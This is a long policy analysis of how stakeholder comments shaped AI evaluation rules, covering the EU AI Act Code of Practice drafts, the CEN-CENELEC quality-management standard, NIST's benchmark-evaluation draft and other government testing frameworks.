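Leaving tests for discrimination to the builders of applications also has a practical weakness. Suppose a model slightly favours men when it ranks job applications, so that hiring tools based on it advance 40% of men and 36% of women. An employer with 200 applicants of each sex who measured that gap would get a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 14 percentage points, and could easily conclude there was no problem. The model's developer could run 20,000 test applications for each sex, which would narrow the interval to about 3 to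 5 points. But the developer doesn't know what cutoff each employer uses or how much weight a recruiter gives the score. Developers and employers can each find problems that the other would miss, which is a reason to test at both stages.

The drafters' explanation is credible but doesn't rule out lobbying. Google and Microsoft may have persuaded them with the same legal argument that later appeared in the box, or the drafters may have reached it on their own. Dated notes from the drafters' meetings might show which happened. The final text refers to risks to fundamental rights in general, but discrimination did not return to the mandatory list. Torchio and Goodger want a future revision to add it.

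### Who has to let outsiders test a model?

From the start, some participants asked the drafters for a stricter external evaluation duty than the one in the first draft, while others asked them to make it voluntary. According to the box in the second draft, providers argued that there were too few qualified evaluators. They also feared a de facto approval system, in which a company could not release a model until an outsider had cleared it.

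The drafters responded by narrowing the duty. Under the second draft, a developer needed an external assessment of a risk only if it could not provide "sufficient evidence" that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to do the assessment itself. If it then searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own staff and explain why. The drafters described the revision as "a direct response to feedback" and set out the providers' objections at length, so the link between the feedback and the change is documented.

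*Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls this probably the draft's most notable change in favour of industry. Organisations concerned with the long-term dangers of AI still wanted a mandatory duty. So did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so companies and safety researchers were not entirely on opposite sides.

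The third draft reversed the default by requiring external assessment before release for every systemic risk that a developer had identified, unless the developer qualified for an exemption. A "safely derived" model, such as a compressed copy of one that had already passed, was exempt. So was a "similarly safe" model, which had to meet a list of conditions. It could have no abilities or ways of being used that the comparison model lacked, and its scores on relevant benchmarks had to be "all lower or equal". A developer that found no assessor now had to count the missing assessment as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model was safe enough.

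The benchmark condition is stricter than it looks because a new model can fail it by chance. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an equally capable old one on five benchmarks. Because of random variation, the new model has roughly an even chance of scoring higher on each. If the results are independent, it has about a 1 in 32 chance of scoring higher on none of them. The third draft allowed a small margin of error for safely derived models, but not in this condition.

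The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the third draft "considerably diluted" overall but welcomed this part because it made it harder for companies to exempt themselves. The drafters said they had clarified "similarity" because stakeholders asked them to, so the link between feedback and the clearer criteria is documented. They did not explain in the box why the duty itself became broader. That change matches what safety organisations had requested, but several of the drafters were AI safety researchers and may already have favoured it.

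The drafters also made some concessions to companies in the same draft. They postponed the duty until November 2025 because of continuing worries that there might be too few evaluators, and they let a company refuse an evaluator who would not protect confidential information. In the boxes, they attribute both changes to stakeholders' concerns.

The two sides were no closer on external assessment after the last round of comments. The European technology policy think tank interface (2025) argued that strict external assessment was vital to the integrity of companies' safety processes and described the question as "fiercely contested". According to the law firm Slaughter and May, industry bodies still complained that the assessments were "burdensome". The industry paper in the lobby register proposed that the code encourage external assessment, not require it. It noted that the AI Act allows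 internal or external testing, and that researchers had not yet agreed how to tell whether an external test was valid.

The final text, by Samwald and colleagues, requires signatories to use independent external evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is similarly safe to one that already complies or the developer can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The industry paper had proposed encouraging outside assessment only when a model posed additional risk and a qualified assessor was available. Industry therefore didn't prevent the requirement, but the two exemptions roughly correspond to its conditions.

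The duty's effect will depend on how often companies can use the exemptions. Torchio and Goodger expect that outside evaluation may become normal for major releases because companies want to set new models apart from old ones. A company that advertises its new model as the best yet at programming would find it awkward to tell the AI Office that the model is no more capable of cyberattacks than the last one. The exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator is harder to police, since the company runs the search.

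### How thorough does a test have to be?

In the first round, participants asked what the drafters meant by "scientific rigour" and "state-of-the-art" evaluations. The second draft added definitions, and the drafters attributed most of these changes to the requests. A rigorous evaluation needed internal validity, meaning its result is correct for the test itself, and external validity, meaning the result also gives some information about the model's behaviour elsewhere. Other researchers also had to be able to reproduce the evaluation.

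The second draft added numerical targets, which the drafters described as preliminary. For example:

- 80% of the evaluations behind a report on the highest level of risk should be state of the art.
- 75% of all the evaluations in a report should have high validity.
- Other people should have reproduced 50% of the evaluations for the highest level of risk.
- Developers should spend 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as on their largest project outside safety.

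The last target was about elicitation, which means bringing out a model's capabilities, for example with better prompts, additional training or software tools.

The drafters removed all the targets in the third draft, mainly because companies could meet the numbers without achieving their purpose. For example, a developer with four valid evaluations out of eight (50%) could reach 75% (12 of 16) by adding eight easy, valid evaluations on minor questions, without fixing any of the four invalid ones. The drafters also thought that counting hours spent on elicitation did not suit the size and structure of many companies.

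The boxes on evaluation don't attribute these deletions to commenters. Developers probably welcomed them, since CSIS describes general industry pushback against detailed obligations, but there is no known request to delete these particular targets. The targets also had real weaknesses.

The drafters replaced them with a description of what evaluators need. A team should, as necessary, be able to fine-tune the model, use a version without safeguards, and read the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. It also needs enough computing power and engineering help to notice when a software bug or a refusal has lowered a score. The draft gave 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. That is plenty of time to run a benchmark but short for an uplift study that has to recruit and train a hundred people.

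These criteria are in some ways more useful than the targets. An outside evaluator who gets three days and no access to the unprotected model can cite them when objecting. A target for the percentage of valid evaluations would have made it harder for that evaluator to show what the developer had done wrong.

The standard for elicitation became easier to meet. Under the second draft, developers had to roughly match the effort they put into their leading research outside safety when testing for the most severe risks. Under the third, their effort had to be state of the art but also "proportionate", and to match what realistic attackers could do. This standard makes sense if the only plausible attackers are amateurs, but it could be too weak if a developer underestimates who will get hold of the model.

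The timing of tests also changed. The second draft would have required developers to repeat evaluations at least every six months. The third draft replaced this schedule with triggers, such as a serious incident or a significant increase in a model's abilities. The general review of a company's safety framework went from once a year in the first draft to every six months in the second, then back to once a year in the third, or sooner if something important changed. For this change, the drafters cited providers, who preferred reviews after material changes and complained of paperwork that did little for safety. Fixed dates have an advantage over triggers because a review starts even if nobody has noticed a change.

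### What developers report, and to whom

Signatories document their tests in a Model Report for the AI Office. The first draft required this report to match the one a company used for its own decisions. Some respondents warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving research into risks before it began. The drafters removed the requirement and instead asked for the reasoning behind the decision to release the model.

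Providers also worried that sending a report before release would look like a request for permission. In response, the drafters clarified in the second draft that the report was due when the model went on the market. They encouraged but did not require companies to send it two weeks earlier.

Each round reduced how much of this information providers had to publish. After providers complained that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act, the second draft let them remove sensitive commercial information and publish a model card or system card, the documents that companies often release with a new model. The drafters credited that change to providers. The third draft required publication only "where necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The drafters said they wanted to align the code better with the Act. Providers had made that argument one round earlier,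 but the drafters didn't cite them. The final text provides for publishing summaries under a similar condition.

The third draft did give the AI Office one new way to learn about a model early. It required a developer to assess whether its safety framework was adequate for the model, and to submit that assessment within four weeks of notifying the office that the model would meet the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The assessment had to include forecasts of the model's abilities and plans for testing it. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the sharing of information before deployment and wanted it strengthened. The industry paper recommended deleting the assessment on the grounds that a developer would usually have to write it before training had finished, when it would know little about the model's actual risks.

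Torchio and Goodger list adequacy assessments among the provisions missing from the final text. They regret that the AI Office receives full reports only at release, when it may be too late to act on a dangerous new ability. Industry's objection had some merit, since an early forecast can be badly wrong, but the forecast was meant to give the regulator time to prepare, which a final report can't do.

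### Grading the changes

Several changes in the third draft went against developers' interests. After multiple requests, the drafters extended how long companies must keep records of serious incidents from 12 months to 36. Outside researchers who test a released model gained free credits to use it and access to versions without some of the safeguards. Companies could delay publication of the researchers' findings by at most 30 days in most cases, down from the 60 days suggested in the second draft. The final text also gives evaluators free access to a model's most capable versions, according to Torchio and Goodger.

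| Change | Version | Closest known request | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation needed only in certain cases | Second | Providers wanted it to be voluntary | Documented link |
| Model Report need not match the internal one | Second | Unnamed respondents | Documented link |
| Commercial information may be removed from public reports | Second | Providers | Documented link |
| Discrimination leaves the mandatory list | Third | Google and Microsoft | Matching request |
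| External evaluation becomes the rule, with exemptions | Third | Safety organisations | Matching request |
| Clearer test for a "similar" model | Third | Unnamed stakeholders | Documented link |
| Numerical targets for evaluations removed | Third | None known | No link |
| Six-monthly framework reviews become yearly | Third | Mainly providers | Documented link |
| Publication only where necessary | Third | Providers said publication went beyond the Act | Matching request |
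| Incident records kept for 36 months | Third | Multiple stakeholders | Documented link |
| Model-specific adequacy assessments removed | Final | Industry paper | Matching request |

Providers are the only group the drafters name in these documented links. This is partly because providers had the most to say about the cost of each duty, and they could also explain their objections in the provider workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory found similar concessions on copyright, where "due diligence" on other parties' datasets became "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

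### The code in use

The code has applied since August 2, 2025. According to Torchio and Goodger, the AI Office gave signatories a one-year grace period for models released after that date and promised to be more lenient with them over proceedings and fines. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a penalty over the evaluation duties or published a revised code. A review is due by 2027.

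Little public evidence shows how signatories have carried out the duties. A company that releases a model without an external evaluation has to justify this to the AI Office, but its public summary may leave the justification out. If a summary lists no external evaluator, readers can't tell whether the model was exempt, the company looked for an evaluator but couldn't find one, or the company ignored the code.

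A detailed system card from 2026 is not evidence that the code made a difference, because the drafters noted in the third draft that publishing such documents was already common practice in the industry. A better test would compare a company's practices before and after it signed, such as how many days outside evaluators had with each model and whether they could use a version without safeguards. The AI Office should be able to make much of that comparison from the reports it receives, if it has enough technical staff. In September 2025, Torchio and Goodger doubted that it did, and contrasted it with the UK's AI Security Institute, which had 250 employees.

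## How do comments work inside formal standards bodies?

Formal standards bodies keep fuller records of comments than any agency in the earlier cases. After a public enquiry, the committee responsible for a draft records its decision on each comment, usually with a reason. But outsiders can seldom read these records, so a person whose comment changed a European standard may never find out.

Formal standards bodies have a large role under the EU's AI Act. The code of practice covers general-purpose models, while formal standards supply the technical detail for "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, are responsible for writing these standards. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

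### From a request to a vote

The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, before the Act became law, and issued a new request in 2025 to match the Act's final text. The deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a Council of the EU timeline.

National bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom and DIN in Germany, appoint experts to JTC 21. Four EU-funded organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions also take part. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that the small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management, while the environmental one seems to follow the work without joining technical discussions. All four can argue for a change, but only the national bodies vote.

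Before the public sees a draft, experts in the working group comment on it, an editor revises it, and European Commission officials check it against the AI Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts for the Act and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. The Commission keeps advising the committee afterwards, so a change made after a public enquiry may be a response to the Commission rather than to public comments.

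After the national bodies send in their comments and votes in the enquiry, the committee works through the comments, and the members normally hold a second, formal vote on the revised text. To pass, a draft needs support from enough countries, and those countries must have enough of the population. A draft approved by 20 of 30 countries can meet the country requirement but still fail on population if the ten opponents include Germany, France and Italy.

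Even an approved standard gives companies no presumption of compliance until the Commission assesses it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

A separate committee, SC 42, writes international AI standards for ISO and the IEC. SC 42 and JTC 21 have developed a standard on logging together, and CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international text directly. But the Commission judged that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, did not suit the AI Act because its concept of risk and its objective differ from the Act's. JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard for the Act.

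### How one comment travels

Commenters fill in a table with one row for each point. In an invented example, the draft requires providers to test a system "at planned intervals".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| From | A national standards body |
| Clause | 8.4, second paragraph |
| Type | Technical |
| Reason | A provider could plan one test every ten years |
| Proposed text | "at least every 12 months and after each substantial modification" |
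| Committee's decision | Accepted in part. "After each substantial modification" added; no fixed interval, because systems change at different rates |

Researchers can trace changes to comments on the form with much less guesswork than to letters, because they don't have to infer which provision a commenter means or what wording would satisfy them. Commenters also label each row as general, technical or editorial, which helps to separate technical changes from rewording.

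A researcher could use this table to record a documented link for half of the request and see why the other half failed. Comparing the two drafts alone would reveal a new phrase about modifications, but not who had prompted it. Even the table can't show which of several identical requests was decisive.

A comment from a member of the public must first pass through a national committee, which prepares its country's position. If the committee leaves the comment out, the European table of comments may not show that anyone made it.

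The next filter is the editor of the standard, who drafts an answer to every comment. Participants who disagree can ask the group to reconsider. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) gives the timetable for several drafts. For a draft on accuracy and robustness, the editor circulated answers to the working group's own comments in December 2025. The group accepted requests for reconsideration until January 27 and reviewed them on January 28 and 30.

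This arrangement gives the editor considerable influence, because the editor's answer to a comment stands unless somebody objects in time. Small groups may not have time to check hundreds of answers, and members of the public who commented through a national body depend on a delegate to object for them.

Standards bodies are also obliged to reply mainly to other institutions. CEN says in its report on the EU's standardisation regulation that it replied to all comments from standards bodies and the Commission. That is a better record than NIST's, but when a British charity sends its comments to BSI, CEN replies to BSI rather than to the charity.

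### The first standard to finish

The quality management standard, prEN 18286 in draft, was the first of the AI Act standards to complete this route. It supports Article 17 of the Act, whose requirements for providers of high-risk systems include procedures for testing and validating a system before, during and after development. The standard therefore deals more with how a company organises its tests than with what score a system has to reach.

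Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the enquiry on the draft ran for 12 weeks, from October 30, 2025 to January 22, 2026, and that 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment. The enquiry drew 1,288 comments, and the draft failed because too few countries voted in favour and their combined population was too small.

The number of JTC 21's comments is not comparable with the 76 entries on NIST's list for the second draft of its risk framework, because NIST counted commenters and JTC 21 counted separate points. Amazon's letter to NIST proposed eleven edits, so it would have filled at least eleven rows in a JTC 21 table. Different countries may also have submitted the same point.

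By February the editor had prepared an answer to every comment, and the group planned a five-day meeting in London in early March to consider objections. Even at eight hours a day, discussing all 1,288 comments would have left less than two minutes for each. The group must therefore have accepted most of the editor's answers without discussion, unless it did much of the work outside the meeting.

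National timetables also made it harder to comment in time. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German catalogue entry for the draft, gives a publication date of February 20 and a comment deadline of April 20. By that deadline, the European enquiry had been closed for almost three months and the London meeting was over. German experts could have commented earlier through DIN's committee, but a member of the public who waited for the German edition would have missed the main round. DIN also charged at least €149.80 for the draft. Access was easier in Greece, where the text of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) appeared on the national standards body's comment site.

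Few people seem to have used the public route in Britain. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* page for the draft, which accepted comments online, shows 23 comments. Other people may have emailed theirs, and the count may not be final.

### A reason to vote no

The failed vote may have helped the commenters. Three months earlier, CEN and CENELEC had adopted an exceptional fast track for the AI Act standards, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Under it, a draft that passes the enquiry skips the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments only in the next version. Because prEN 18286 failed the enquiry, the committee had to deal with the comments on it before publication.

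The fast track can give a national delegation a reason to vote against a draft it mostly supports. Suppose a delegation likes a draft on accuracy but thinks one of its tests uses too small a sample. If it votes yes and the draft passes, companies will follow that test until the committee publishes a new version. If it votes no and the draft fails, the committee has to consider the correction now. Nothing public shows that any country did this with prEN 18286, and given the 1,288 comments, delegations may simply have had many objections.

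The same decision created a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see each draft for "information and final comments" before the enquiry. The two bodies defended the measures as a balance between speed and inclusiveness. The delay was a real problem, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists the late standards among the reasons companies faced a heavier burden than the EU had expected. But for standards that pass on the fast track, the enquiry becomes mostly a yes-or-no vote, and the best time to influence the text is earlier, when only insiders can see it.

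### What changed in the text?

The revised quality management standard passed its formal vote, which iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists as ending on June 11, 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication at the end of July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on October 14, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

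BSI described the draft's scope as covering the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The final scope, reproduced on StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page, omits "improvement". This is only a rewording unless the committee also removed matching requirements from the body of the standard, in which case a provider could keep using an adequate but mediocre test procedure without having to look for a better one.

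No known comment proposed removing the word, so the grade is "no link". The committee's table probably gives the reason. The word may have been removed because a country objected, because the Commission thought it went beyond Article 17, or because an editor wanted a shorter sentence.

The successful vote is weak evidence that comments improved the draft. Enough countries changed their position between January and June for the standard to pass, and revisions to the draft are the obvious explanation. But the committee was also under pressure to deliver a standard by August, and some delegations may have decided that an imperfect standard was better than none.

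The standards that deal most directly with testing were further behind. In February 2026 the draft on accuracy and robustness was on its way to the Commission for review before its enquiry, and the working group was still adjusting the draft on measuring bias. According to a later fact sheet on Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality website, JTC 21 had 18 published standards and 35 in development. The quality management standard is therefore a useful test of the procedure, but gives little idea of how a dispute over a metric or threshold would end.

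### Why the tables stay closed

Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in their work. Their code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about who else took part or whom they work for. The number of comments on prEN 18286 is public because the trade unions' newsletter reported it.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which also investigated the EU code, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to have the minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations made public. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

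The commercial argument against disclosure is stronger for drafts than for comment tables. Standards bodies sell their standards, and some buyers could use a nearly final draft instead. They couldn't easily use a list of comments and decisions that way, although it may quote parts of the text. The committee could also publish the table after the standard, when disclosure can no longer disrupt the negotiations.

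In a letter of April 30, 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), the European Ombudsman noted that the EU's Court of Justice had found a public interest in releasing finished harmonised standards but had not decided about minutes and lists of participants. The inquiry ended on November 25. The Ombudsman found no maladministration, according to the summary *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews their standards before approving them. The Ombudsman did encourage the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency. Those suggestions are addressed only to the Commission, so the bodies' meetings will stay closed unless CEN and CENELEC agree to open them or the EU changes the rules.

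### Who sits on the committee?

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory looked up where JTC 21's members worked and concluded in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half came from companies and consultancies. The standards bodies do not publish members' employers, and even their internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Any outside count therefore depends on matching names to employers using other sources, which can be out of date or wrong.

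The committee ran its own survey in spring 2025, which the Commission cites as showing that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. This appears to contradict the campaigners, but they could both be right if they classify self-employed consultants differently. Suppose a committee of 100 has 40 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants and 45 people from universities, charities and public bodies. Business has 55% if the consultants count as business, but the non-business groups have 60% if the consultants count as independents. The campaigners wanted consultants to disclose their clients, which would help to settle how to classify each consultant.

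The survey received responses from 146 of 195 eligible participants, and ETUC warns that they may not be representative. More than half of the respondents, or at least 74 people, belonged to the non-business groups. Those groups' share of the committee could be as low as 38% if none of the 49 people who didn't answer belonged to them, and would be at least 63% if all 49 did.

The Commission defends a large role for industry, arguing that writing standards takes technical expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. It also rejects the campaigners' proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude AI providers. That is a good objection to a ban but not to disclosure, since a committee can include a Microsoft engineer and still tell the public who employs them.

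Membership counts are only a rough guide to influence over the comments because they don't measure participation. A member who attends every meeting and writes proposed text probably has more influence than five who rarely attend.

### NIST's zero drafts

NIST has tried to let the public contribute earlier through its "zero drafts" pilot, which began in 2025. It writes a preliminary standard with public input, then offers it to a private-sector standards body as a starting point. One of the first topics was testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. NIST published an outline in July 2025 and took comments on it until September.

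People who can't spend years on a committee can contribute to a zero draft with one email. As with a request for information, they can influence the structure of the draft. Committee members then have to argue for any change to that first text, such as removing reporting if the draft treats it as a main part of testing, or adding it if the draft leaves it out.

However, a request has to pass two steps to reach the finished standard. If a company that hosts open models asks NIST to make evaluators publish their test code, NIST first has to put the request in the zero draft, and the standards committee then has to keep it. The first step is hard to trace because a heading in an outline, such as "reporting results", can grow into five pages that match dozens of comments. At the second step, outsiders can compare the public zero draft with the finished standard, but the committee's reasons for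 any change are likely to be as hard to see as JTC 21's.

The committee may also have other texts to work from. By February 2026, SC 42 had approved a project on evaluating large language models. In April, Singapore proposed another standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View 30 April 2026* (2026). If a committee combined a zero draft with proposals like these, a requirement to publish test code could have come from any of them.

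## What can outsiders check when comments are not published?

When an agency keeps comments private, outsiders can compare its drafts, but they can match the changes only with letters that commenters chose to post themselves. NIST has kept private the comments on AI 800-2, its January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, though at least three commenters posted their letters. NIST has not released a revised version, so nobody outside the agency can yet tell whether any comment changed the text.

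### What the benchmark draft covers

The draft is mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, and NIST divides the draft's practices into three groups. The first covers decisions before a test, when evaluators define what they want to learn and choose benchmarks that measure it. For example, a law firm comparing two models might reject a well-known bar exam because the developers may have trained both models on its questions.

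The second group covers the test itself. Evaluators design a protocol, write the code, run the test and look for bugs. They also choose settings, such as the wording of the prompt and the number of trials per question. The third group covers analysis and reporting, including statistical uncertainty, which data to share and how to qualify a claim. For example, if a model scores 87% on chemistry questions, the report should make clear that this does not establish that the model can do a chemist's job.

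NIST says the draft reflects its AI centre's experience of evaluating models with "leading U.S. AI organizations". Companies could therefore have influenced the text through this joint work before anyone commented, and outsiders would have no comment letter to compare with the draft.

NIST didn't explain why it plans not to publish the feedback, and it has handled comments on other documents differently. A few months before it released the benchmark draft, NIST (2025) promised to post every comment on two drafts about protecting sensitive government information, with contact details redacted. For the outline of its zero draft on AI testing, NIST (2025) made submissions part of the public record and said it might acknowledge significant contributions. Commenters on the second draft of AI 800-1 could use a public docket, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page.

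Anyone can ask for the emails about AI 800-2 under the Freedom of Information Act, though the Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A request takes time, and the person making it has to know that the comments exist.

### What two groups asked for

Researchers at Princeton University posted the most detailed of the known letters, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal of testing, alongside capability. They divide reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it still works when conditions change, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures cause.

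An average score can hide how consistent an agent is. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times, and both succeed 70% of the time. Agent A always completes the same seven tasks and always fails the other three. Agent B has a 70% chance of success on every attempt at every task. B's chance of completing a given task all five times is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so on average it will do this for fewer than two of the ten tasks. A company could give A its seven tasks and keep the other three for people, but it couldn't divide the work this way with B.

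The researchers based their requests on a study of more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. They describe these findings as preliminary, and the study used a limited set of benchmarks.

The other detailed letter came from 18 civil society groups. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) asked for explicit civil rights requirements and for benchmarks specific to areas such as housing and lending. EPIC (2026) announced that it had joined the letter, which CDT and CAIDP also signed.

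The groups wanted evaluators to test for two kinds of discrimination. In disparate treatment, a model responds differently to people who differ only in a protected characteristic. For instance, it might suggest different neighbourhoods to two home buyers with the same budget and preferences because one says she is Black. In disparate impact, a model's results disadvantage one group, even if the model has no information about anyone's race. For example, a model that recommends homes near a buyer's current address could reproduce existing segregation.

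The National Fair Housing Alliance tried NIST's draft on several models that recommended homes to buyers. It concluded that the most important decisions came in the first group of practices, because even a well-run test can miss a harm that nobody decided to measure. People who checked the raw data also found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. Companies are often in the best position to provide this kind of practical evidence from using a draft.

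| Part of the draft | Princeton researchers | Civil rights groups |
|---|---|---|
| Defining objectives | List reliability alongside capability | Include both kinds of discrimination in high-stakes uses |
| Choosing benchmarks | Check that a benchmark allows repeated runs and varied conditions | Record whether a benchmark can detect gaps between protected groups |
| Running the test | Repeat tasks, vary the prompts and ask agents how confident they are | Add human review, red-teaming and field tests |
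| Reporting | Report variation between runs and the worst outcomes | Report results for each protected group |

The Princeton requests are closer to what NIST had already written. The draft mentions robustness, lists the number of trials as a setting and describes measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. NIST may accept the requests more readily because of this overlap, but it would also be harder to prove that they had any effect. If the next version recommends five trials per task, NIST could have reached that number from its own research.

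The civil rights groups' requests would be easier to trace if they succeeded, because the groups asked for tests of "historical redlining" and "geographic steering", which few other commenters on a benchmark guide are likely to mention. But these requests look less likely to succeed. The White House told NIST in 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, and several of the requests are for mandatory steps, which don't fit easily into voluntary guidance. If the final text omits discrimination, outsiders won't know whether NIST rejected the argument, considered it out of scope or followed White House policy.

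In a third letter, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons asked NIST to treat behavioural safety as a separate area of evaluation. It also asked for guidance on tests used in certification, because insurers and regulators increasingly rely on the results.

None of these three letters comes from a large AI company. NIST posted every comment on the drafts of the risk framework, and about half came from businesses and their associations, so the posted letters on AI 800-2 are probably an unrepresentative sample. An outsider could therefore assign the wrong grade. Suppose NIST drops its suggestion that evaluators release transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test. The Princeton researchers strongly supported this suggestion. Even if six companies had privately asked NIST to delete it, an outsider would record "no link", because the only known request was to keep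 it.

### No final version, and a second draft

As of early December 2026, NIST's list of announcements from its AI centre includes no revised or final version of AI 800-2. NIST numbered its next evaluation draft in a different series, as SP 2400-801, so a revision of AI 800-2 could also appear under a new number. None of the requests in the table has a grade yet.

NIST released SP 2400-801, the draft on uplift studies, on November 24, 2026, and comments are due by February 22, 2027. It isn't clear whether NIST will publish them.

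Publishing the comments would be especially useful for this draft because the choice of comparison group and the sample size can determine whether a study finds any uplift. Suppose a developer asks NIST to let the comparison group use older AI models, and a biosecurity group asks for a larger sample. If the final version allowed older models and outsiders could see only the biosecurity group's letter, they would not know that the developer had asked for that change.

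### The White House's testing framework

The White House held no open consultation on its framework for testing advanced models, and the public has not seen a draft. President Trump ordered the framework in June 2026, and officials finished it by their August 1 deadline. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The tests measure hacking ability, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.

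The White House did not disclose which metrics it would use in its AI testing framework, how it would report results, or when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework gives the government 30 days to examine a model before release. Its benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

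Officials have a good reason to keep the benchmarks secret: if developers knew the test questions, they could train a model on them, and its score would no longer show what it could do on a new problem. Secret thresholds also make it harder for a company to keep a model just below the level that triggers a review. Neither argument justifies withholding the unclassified part, such as who runs the tests, what access the testers need and what happens after a worrying result. Officials may have other reasons, such as protecting companies' confidential information, but they could remove that information before publication.

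In September, CDT and Americans for Responsible Innovation led a letter from more than 25 organisations on the left and right asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had previewed the finished framework with selected companies and had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that has read it can prepare the right documents and model access months before a release. Without that lead time, a competitor may have to delay its launch or skip a voluntary review that its customers come to expect.

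The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders can't assign even the lowest grade, "no link", because that requires two versions of a text or a known request, and they have neither. From the press reports, they can tell only that three companies could have asked for changes.

### The international network's guidance

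The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. In July 2026, it released *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated evaluation for people who test other organisations' models. There was no known public draft or open call for comments.

Some outsiders did meet the network while it was working out its position. NIST's AI centre hosted members, companies and "other technical organizations" in San Diego in December 2025, and the network published its first points of agreement in February. These reflect many of the centre's own efforts, including its benchmark draft, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The network then met in Seoul in July alongside industry leaders and civil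 society groups. But that meeting coincided with the completion of the guide, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains, so it was probably too late for major changes. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

The guide builds on AI 800-2 and repeatedly refers readers to the January draft for more detail. Comments on that draft had closed in March, but NIST had not published its response. If NIST later changes a practice because of a comment, evaluators following the international guide may still use the draft version.

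Open comments might have improved some of the guide's advice. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators use 70–80% of a benchmark to adjust their prompts and keep 20–30% for the reported result, so that they don't tune the prompts to the questions they report on. An evaluator who kept a quarter of a 200-question benchmark would report a score from only 50 questions. If the model answered 60% of them correctly, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 for all 200. The guide warns that these percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more, but an evaluator who works with small benchmarks could have suggested a minimum number for the final test.

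The guide also leaves open which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize. Small evaluation firms, which are among its intended readers, could have described which steps they can afford. The French institute has since published advice on the same question.

A match between a comment and a published text can be weak evidence of influence, as one reference in the guide shows. The guide excludes tests of AI agents from its scope, but for agent reliability it refers readers to the study that the Princeton researchers described in their letter to NIST. NIST's AI centre belongs to the network and could have shared the study after reading the letter, but the study was already public and any member could have found it. The guide also presents repeated trials mainly as a way to reduce uncertainty, balanced against cost. The Princeton researchers had criticised NIST's draft for this,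 because they wanted consistency measured as a property in its own right.

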